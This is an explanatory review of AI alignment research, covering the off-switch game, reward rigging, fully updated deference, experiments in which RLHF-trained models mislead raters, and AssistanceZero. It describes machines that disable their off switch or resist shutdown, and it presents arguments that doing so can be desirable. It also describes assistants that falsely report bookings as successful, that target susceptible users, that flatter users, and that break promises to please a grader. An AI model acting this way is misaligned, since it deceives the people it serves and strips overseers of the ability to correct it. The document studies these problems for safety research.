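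In a gridworld version of the career example, entering a square with money gave a banker a reward of 10, and entering one with a stethoscope gave a doctor a reward of 1. Each step subtracted 0.1. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the riggable system avoided asking either. Until it asked, its learning process gave each career a probability of one half, so its expected reward for going straight to the money was ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Its true reward was −0.1, but it could have earned 0.9.

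Exact Bayesian inference about a fixed θ is uninfluenceable, since θ is a fact about the environment and the likelihood already accounts for the machine's actions. A reward network that a developer freezes before training the policy can't be rigged either, because nothing the policy does changes it. But protecting the learning process from the system doesn't make the learned reward correct. The CUDA agent still hides errors under a frozen network, because the network has already learned to reward logs that look good.

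Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable, by having the system pursue the reward it would have learned under some fixed default policy. For example, a developer might ask it to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the system on. The system can still write its own message, but doing so gives it no information about what the person would have written. But a process that lets people change the reward as they go along will almost certainly be riggable, so developers who want a guarantee against this have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

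### The off-switch game

A machine's choice to accept or resist shutdown is the simplest test of whether uncertainty about the reward makes it safer. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the machine can carry out an action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to press the off switch.

Suppose the action is worth +1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −2 otherwise. Switching off is worth 0. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. If the person knows which case holds but makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, deferring is worth

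$$0.6 \times 0.95 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 0.05 \times 2 = 0.53$$

so the machine defers. The off switch is useful to it because the person's decision contains information that it lacks.

Now suppose the machine assigns a 99% probability to the action being good. Acting is worth 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97, and deferring is worth 0.94. The machine gains more by avoiding the person's occasional mistakes than it loses by ignoring their knowledge, so it disables the switch. With these figures, it stops deferring when that probability passes 97.4%.

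Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never errs, deferring is always at least as good as the alternatives, and strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. For people who do err, they derive a formula. Let the machine's belief about the action's value U be normal with mean μ and variance σ², and let π(U) be the probability that the person lets the action go ahead. The advantage of deferring over the better alternative is

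$$\Delta = \sigma^2 \, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d\pi}{dU}\right] - |\mu| \, P(\text{correction})$$

A correction is a decision that overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is what the machine gains because the person's decision depends on the action's value, and it grows with the machine's uncertainty. The second term is the loss corrections would cause if the person made them at random. As σ² shrinks to zero, only this loss remains, so the machine has no reason to allow corrections. This is sometimes desirable. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

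*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions under which a machine in an assistance game never keeps running when an attentive person would have asked it to stop. Two of these conditions are that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the machine knows what the person observes.

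In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. More uncertainty made the machine more likely to defer but less able to pick actions worth proposing, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### How a wrong model produces too much confidence

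In the off-switch game, acting is better on average when a model is 99% confident and the evidence supports that confidence. The danger is that a model may become this confident without enough evidence.

An observation model can do this by counting the same evidence several times, as with the commuter's habit. Suppose the machine starts at 60% and sees the person quickly approve three similar plans. If its model treats the approvals as independent and multiplies the odds by 4 for each, the odds rise from 1.5 to 96, and the machine becomes 99% sure. But if the three approvals came from one habit, or from the same misleading log, the odds should rise only to 6, or 86%. At 86%, deferring is worth 0.80 and acting is worth 0.57.

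The error also changes how the machine interprets the off switch. When it is 99% sure that the action is good, it treats a press as one of the mistakes the person makes 5% of the time, and still puts the odds at 5 to 1 that the action is good. At 86%, a press would have lowered the probability to 24%, and the machine would have stopped.

The reward function can also be at fault. In one game in Carey (2017), *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a safe action is worth 1 to the person and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the machine's reward for the risky action 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty machine then gets 2 or 54 from the risky action, so it chooses that action whatever the person tells it about θ, even though it is as uncertain about θ as it should be.

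The sign error and θ = 1 coincide 5% of the time, which contributes an average loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person loses on average however they play. An off switch that the machine can ignore doesn't help. If Carey hard-codes the machine to obey the switch, the person can average 0.9. But if the machine can avoid the state in which the switch works, the faulty version will avoid it.

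Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same trouble, and that testing the model's predictions may not reveal the error. Suppose a machine's world model treats two different actions as one. The machine could correctly predict every time that the person will choose "this action", yet always carry out the worse of the two itself. It would then be allowed to act alone because its predictions had all been correct. Carey instead proposes a small, verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system is wrong.

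*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) found that the range of rewards a robot can represent also affects how much it obeys. A robot whose model lacks features the person cares about obeys less than it should, while one with extra, irrelevant features obeys more. It is therefore safer for designers to include too many features than too few. With spurious features, by contrast, removing irrelevant inputs improved the learned reward.

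### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the machine's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this possibility into a general argument against relying on uncertainty to make machines accept shutdown.

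Suppose a machine thinks that one of two goals is right, with equal probability, and each goal scores outcomes from 0 to 100. A compromise between the goals scores 40 on whichever is right. People know the right goal but are less capable, so they would score 60 if the machine shut down. If these are its only options, the machine accepts shutdown. But if it can also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows the right goal, and then pursue that goal for a score of 95, it does that instead. The machine's uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to learn from people without giving it a lasting reason to obey them.

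Arbital argues that making the right goal impossible to learn wouldn't work, because the machine accepts shutdown only if it expects people to pursue the right goal, and in that case it can learn the goal by watching them. Uncertainty that no observation could reduce doesn't help either, because the machine would maximise the average of the remaining goals, as Ramachandran and Amir's result implies.

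This matters when the machine's prior excludes the truth, because the machine then can't learn the right answer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Its uncertainty about the colour gives it a reason to study people's tastes, but no observation will make it doubt that it should make paperclips. A machine that can foresee what it will eventually conclude also has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

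*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether this treatment of shutdown is desirable or a flaw. Rohin Shah, the first author of the 2019 study of learned planners, considers it desirable, arguing that parents serve a toddler who angrily wishes them dead better by ignoring the wish. Shah also expects a correctly specified machine to be very patient. If it had a billion years ahead of it, delaying a thousand years to learn one more fact about the reward would lose about a millionth of the total. The delay would be worthwhile if it had a better than one-in-a-million chance of doubling the result.

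Other defenders argue that fully updated deference isn't a separate problem from having a wrong prior. If the prior includes the true reward and the machine's beliefs are accurate, the machine is right that shutdown would make things worse. Critics can accept this and still think their argument succeeds. They want an off switch because they expect the prior or the observation model to be wrong, and uncertainty about the reward doesn't protect them from that.

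The dispute is then about how much damage a slightly wrong model would do. One worry is that human values are fragile, so a small error in the observation model leads to a slightly wrong reward and then to catastrophe. Shah takes this seriously but doubts that a system would so easily infer a reward that permits murder, given the amount of evidence that people don't want to be murdered.

Critics answer that everyday behaviour contains little information about distant futures. A Boltzmann model ranks possible futures by how people's actions today affect the likelihood of each, and hardly anyone chooses actions for those effects. Shah replies that a realistic model would also learn from what people say, and people can say that some futures are terrible. But words are vague, and people can only usefully compare outcomes if they know what happened in each, so the misleading log is a problem here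 too.

Neither side has a proof. The misspecification theorems show that small errors can be harmless or disastrous, depending on which rewards the model allows. If a machine can disable its own off switch, the burden of proof should fall on those who expect the errors to be harmless, because a mistake might be impossible to correct.

Shah doesn't work on assistance games mainly because they need explicit probability distributions over very complicated rewards, and nobody has good methods for computing these. Deep learning searches for a program that performs well in training, and that program would itself have to keep track of what people might want. But training constrains only how the program behaves on the training inputs, and many programs that don't keep track of this would behave identically on those inputs. The objection is weaker if neural networks only approximate parts of an explicitly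 designed assistance game, as they do in AssistanceZero.

### Wants that change

Assistance games also assume that θ stays fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops this assumption. In its formal model, a person's reward function can change over time, and the AI's actions can affect how it changes. The same event can then be good under one of the person's reward functions and bad under another. The paper shows that existing alignment methods may systematically reward questionable influence in this setting.

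Suppose a viewer values an evening of documentaries at 3 and an evening of celebrity gossip at 1, but after a year of watching gossip would value documentaries at 1 and gossip at 5. Compared with always showing documentaries, a recommender that maximises the viewer's satisfaction as they experience it loses 2 points an evening by showing gossip in the first year and gains 2 an evening after that. If it plans more than two years ahead, changing the viewer's tastes increases total satisfaction. The recommender doesn't need to hide anything or exploit an error in its reward model, and the viewer will truthfully say afterwards that they are happy.

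The recommender could instead serve only the tastes that the viewer had at the start. It would then have no reason to show gossip, but it would also never help anyone acquire a taste, even a child who dislikes piano practice but would grow up to love playing. Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual method instead uses the tastes that the viewer would have developed without the recommender. This makes the learning process uninfluenceable, but the actual viewer may not share those tastes. Choosing among these standards requires another normative assumption, which the recommender can't infer from behaviour.

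## Experiments on assistants trained on ratings and assistants that infer the goal

Lang and colleagues' theorems predict that an assistant trained on ratings can learn to make its work look better than it is. Several experiments have tested language models for this, but only some used a reward model trained on people's preferences.

### Raters who approved more wrong answers

The best-known experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), trained small language models on two tasks and had people check the results. In the reading task, the model answered a question about a long story by picking one of two options and arguing for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program. The researchers knew which answers were correct, so they could check the raters' judgments.

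For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so an automatic check rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this check because raters in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

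Thirty-five people judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The table compares their judgements before and after reinforcement learning.

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | Programming, automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of answers raters approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
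| Raters' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers raters approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The answers became hardly any more accurate. After training, the reading model supported wrong options with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments, and the programming model wrote tangled programs that passed the raters' own tests. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program, but the raters' tests revealed mistakes only in the earlier model's program.

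Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but training cut them so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. In a rerun of the original set-up, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

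Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the Chatbot Arena reward model, switched to a newer language model, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but again withheld part of the story, accuracy stayed close to chance. They say reward hacking had already disappeared in this version, because accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. But the reward would also rise while accuracy stayed flat if the model were only becoming more persuasive, and they didn't repeat the study with human raters.

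*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that they withheld the story to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that many companies shorten inputs to save computation. It is reasonable to study people in that position, but the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and didn't mention withholding the story.

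The reading experiment is therefore good evidence that a reward model that can't check the facts will reward persuasion, but poor evidence that ordinary reward-model training misleads people. The programming result is more reliable, although about a third of the problems were also cut short. The critics would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect. However, the reward in that task came from an automatic check, so the result isn't evidence about learned reward models.

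### Assistants that target susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied ratings from a chatbot's users instead of from paid raters. They trained the chatbot directly on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, without a separate reward model. Another language model played the users.

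In one of the four settings, the assistant tried to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned it. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use and gave good ratings to an assistant that provided it.

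Most people wouldn't reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues varied the share of users who did. Even when only 2% did, the assistant learned to identify these users from background information and to encourage only them. Average ratings would barely reveal this, because if an assistant that treats everyone well pleases 98% of users, one that also exploits the other 2% can raise that figure by at most two percentage points.

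Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. But in the booking task, the resulting assistant no longer made false reports but did discourage users from travelling, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to distinguish the harmful assistants from the original model.

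Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, and they describe some of the users' behaviour as unrealistic. The experiment shows that an assistant can learn through training to find and exploit a small group of susceptible users, if such a group exists, but it doesn't show how many real users would reward these behaviours.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the behavior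 to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The checks before release had the same weakness as the reward. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions. This is the best evidence that the problem occurs in a real product, but several things changed at once, so it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI also doesn't say whether either reward came from a network trained on preferences.

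### Siding with the grader

The agreeable and deceptive assistants may simply have learned habits that earned good ratings. A model could also learn to work out what its grader wants and do that, even when it knows that its users or developers want something else. These two kinds of model are hard to tell apart from each other, or from a model that pursues the user's goal, as long as the grader rewards what users want.

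Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) separate these possibilities by changing what a model believes about its grader. They train one copy of the model on invented documents, such as news articles and manuals, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy adopts the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader. Describing only the grader's preference wouldn't be enough, because the model might assume that users share it.

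They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers, while their preferences between other parties changed little. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the task.

| | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
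|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the shorter account, reports a similar result from a second honesty test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports. These versions of o3 were never released, and the grader in the coding documents was an automatic code checker. The study therefore isn't direct evidence about preference-trained reward models, but a policy that has learned to follow its grader might well follow a reward model too.

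Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found a related pattern in four pairs of open models. Across eight settings, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks made the models 32–170% more likely to exploit flaws in how researchers scored them. In one setting, a customer-service assistant was told to send every customer a link for rating the conversation. The test measured how much more often it left out the link for angry customers than for friendly ones, which would raise its average rating without improving the service. Some of the overall increase may come from greater ability, because some of the earlier models struggled to make progress in the harder settings.

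The table shows where the reward in each experiment came from.

| Experiment | Source of the reward | Preference-trained reward model? | People whose responses were studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, reading | Networks trained on human judgements | Yes | Real |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | Two easy tests | No | Real |
| Williams and colleagues | Users' ratings, used directly | No | Simulated |
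| GPT-4o update | Several signals, including users' ratings | Not stated | Real |
| Højmark and colleagues | Reinforcement learning for capabilities | Not the focus of the test | None |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Mostly automatic checks of maths and code | For some models | Simulated |

### A building game with a hidden goal

Assistance games use the person's own goal in place of ratings, but until recently researchers had solved only very small ones, with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger one based on the video game Minecraft.

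A person and an assistant build a house together in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the person can see the plan of the finished house, so the assistant has to infer it from the person's actions. There are over 10^400 possible plans. Both can move around, place blocks and break them. The pair earns 1 point for each block placed or broken correctly and loses 1 for each mistake.

The researchers first trained an assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. The basic version built none of the house on average, and the best of several improved versions built 7%. An assistant that doesn't yet know the plan usually places blocks wrongly, so the PPO assistant soon learned to do almost nothing. It played the same game for the same reward as the successful assistant, so using the person's true goal as the reward is not enough if the learning method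 can't handle uncertainty about that goal.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. A neural network takes everything that has happened so far as input and outputs promising actions for the assistant, an estimate of future reward, the probability of each type of block at each location in the plan, and the probability of each action the person might take next. A tree search then simulates many possible continuations, drawing the person's actions from these predictions, and favours the assistant actions with the highest expected reward.

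If $\hat p(\theta \mid h)$ is the network's probability for plan θ after history h, the expected immediate reward for the assistant's action a in state s is

$$\hat R(a) = \sum_\theta \hat p(\theta \mid h) \, R(s, a; \theta)$$

For example, if the network gives a 40% chance that a location should contain stone, placing stone there is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points, so the assistant does better to wait. If the person then places stone next to that location and the probability rises to 70%, the same action is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. Keeping a distribution can help here because the search simulates the person's next action and updates the prediction, so it can anticipate such changes.

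Training is possible because the researchers choose the simulated person's plan and can therefore calculate the true reward. The network learns to predict plans from thousands of games in which the plan is known, much as Schwarzer and colleagues trained a network to infer rewards from behaviour. With real people, the assistant can rely only on its learned predictions.

In 1,000 games with unfamiliar houses, the simulated person working alone took 200 building actions and finished 71% of the house. With AssistanceZero, the person took 158 actions and the pair finished 80%, with the assistant building 27 percentage points of that. The tree search was important for learning a good policy, but the trained network performed just as well without it.

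### Which model of the person works

An assistant that has learned with unrealistic simulated people may misread real ones, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the person. Two were trained by reinforcement learning to build efficiently, one with a version of PPO that approximates Boltzmann rationality and the other with AlphaZero. Three imitated recordings of five real players. The last three used piKL, which combines this imitation with a tree search for actions that bring the house closer to completion. It favours useful actions that a human is also likely to take.

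The table compares the main versions. The middle column shows the geometric average of the probabilities each model assigned to the actions of real people building alone, calculated from the model's prediction loss.

| Model of the person | Typical probability of people's actual actions | Share of the house built alone in 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, approximately Boltzmann | 1 in 200,000 | 96% |
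| AlphaZero | 1 in 940 | 97% |
| Imitation | 15% | 17% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 14% | 44% |
| Real people | | 42% |

The first two models build far faster than people and predict people's actions very poorly. The imitation model predicts them well but builds too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulate. PiKL predicts almost as well and builds at a human pace. The researchers also trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight models. The assistants trained with piKL did best overall, and those trained with the first two models did worst.

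AssistanceZero therefore combines two approaches that are mostly separate in the rest of the evidence. It explicitly includes the probability of each human action given the goal, but a network trained on human data helps to supply that probability. The tree search still relies on the assumption that people pursue their goals fairly well. The human data came from only 18 games, which is small compared with chatbot datasets.

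One experiment, with piKL as the simulated person, compared AssistanceZero with an assistant that predicts the person's next actions, like an autocomplete tool, and with a version of that assistant trained further to imitate a human expert. The simulated person took 245 actions alone, 240 with the predictive assistant, 241 with the further-trained version and 179 with AssistanceZero.

Sixteen real people then each built one house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions in varying order. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for an expert human assistant. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it would break others misplaced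 in the same way.

The experiment didn't include an assistant trained on human preferences. Laidlaw and colleagues say that one would be hard to build, because raters would have to compare single actions, and over half of the assistant's actions are movements. It is hard to say whether stepping left is more helpful than stepping up. The results therefore show that assistance games can work at this scale, but not that they work better than training on ratings.

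They also provide little evidence about manipulation. Both players see every block, the plan never changes, and nobody's approval affects the reward, so the assistant gains nothing by creating a false impression. However, a small change to the reward could create a conflict with the person. In some of the PPO experiments, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, and they warn that it might try to stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

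Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to extend the method to chatbots. The hidden goal would be a written task description. One language model would play the user, and another would use the description to judge whether the chatbot had completed the task. The chatbot would then benefit from asking questions when the task was unclear, and fooling the user wouldn't earn a reward unless it also fooled the judge.

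But the judge is also a grader, and its verdict depends as much on what it sees as on what it knows about the goal. In Williams and colleagues' booking task, a judge that read only the conversation would conclude that the booking had succeeded, while one that also saw the tool's error message would not. For programming, the researchers suggest tests that the user can't see, which a program that only looks right would be less likely to pass.

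### Making one action enough

An assistant can draw too weak a conclusion from a person's action even when it has the right goals on its list. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a robot and a person who take turns placing blocks. "Corrigible" here means that the person can still steer the robot towards the right goal.

Two blocks are already in place, and two more will complete one of two shapes. For shape A, the person's next block has to go at the side. For shape B, it can go at the side or on top. A robot that uses the Boltzmann model with a very high β expects someone who wants A to choose the side every time, and someone who wants B to choose it half the time. If the robot starts with a 30% probability for A and sees a block at the side, the probability becomes

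$$\frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5} = 46\%$$

B is still more likely, so the robot completes B. It also completes B if the person puts the block on top instead. Someone who wants A can't get it whenever the initial probability of A is below one third. A higher β doesn't help, because both positions are equally good for B however rational the person is.

In the proposed solution, the robot assumes that the person has thought about how a simpler robot would react. Someone who wants B would then put the block on top, because this removes any doubt, so the robot concludes that someone who puts it at the side wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in games where each goal can have its own distinguishing action, one round of this reasoning gives the best possible strategy for both players. This avoids the enormous calculations that assistance games usually require.

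The solution depends on people behaving this way, and Milli and Dragan had found that wrongly assuming a person is teaching does more harm than wrongly taking them literally. In the block example, suppose 30% of people want A, 70% want B, and nobody makes a mistake.

| | People who choose freely between equally good positions | People who choose the position that makes their goal clear |
|---|---|---|
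| Robot that takes actions literally | Wrong shape 30% of the time | Wrong shape 30% of the time |
| Robot that assumes people are signalling | Wrong shape 35% of the time | Never wrong |

The second robot fails with people who want B and happen to choose the side, which is 35% of cases (70% × 50%). It does better on average than the first robot if more than about one person in seven is signalling. Its failures are also easier to avoid, because people who want B can learn to put the block on top, whereas people who want A have no action that works with the first robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac similarly argue that their method gives people more control even if it models them imperfectly.

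This is a different kind of control from an off switch, and the robot in the example has no way to deceive anyone. The method also requires listing the possible goals and calculating the best joint behaviour for each, which would be hard to do for a chatbot.

### What a fair test of manipulation would need

To compare the two approaches, researchers would have to give both kinds of assistant a chance to mislead people. The booking task would be a good start, because the tool's error message gives the assistant something to hide, and whether a ticket exists doesn't depend on what the user believes.

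The comparison would also have to separate two differences. AssistanceZero learns from the true goals of simulated people, while the assistants in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned from ratings. An assistant rewarded only when a ticket exists gains nothing by lying about it, even if it has no uncertainty about what the user wants. If it proved more honest than an assistant trained on ratings, the better reward could explain the whole difference. Researchers could separate the effects by training four assistants from the same language model:

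| Reward during training | Acts on one best guess about the goal | Keeps a distribution over goals |
|---|---|---|
| User's rating | Standard training on ratings | Tests whether uncertainty helps when the reward is flawed |
| Whether the user's goal was achieved | Tests whether a better reward is enough | Assistance game |

A fifth assistant could learn from ratings corrected by a model of what the user saw, as Lang and Forré propose. This would test whether a better observation model is enough without access to the true outcome. All five assistants should have the same information about the task, because withholding some of it can determine the result, as the dispute over the reading experiment shows.

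The people in the test should also differ from the simulated people in training. An assistant that has only worked with users who check every booking has never had a chance to fool anyone, so its honesty with them is weak evidence of how it would treat a more trusting user. Some of the test users should be unusually easy to influence, and their results should be reported separately. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including none.

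The experiments could measure success as Wen and colleagues did, by counting how often people approve wrong answers. Ratings wouldn't work, because successful deception improves them. Wen and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise, an assistant might seem more honest just because it makes fewer mistakes. Højmark and colleagues' method could then check whether an assistant stays honest when it believes that its grader rewards something else.

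Simulated users would be enough for early versions, but their weaknesses would come from whoever wrote the simulation. A later version could pay real people to plan fictional trips, with a bonus if the ticket turns out to exist. The bonus would give them a reason to care about the truth without exposing them to the harms in Williams and colleagues' other settings.
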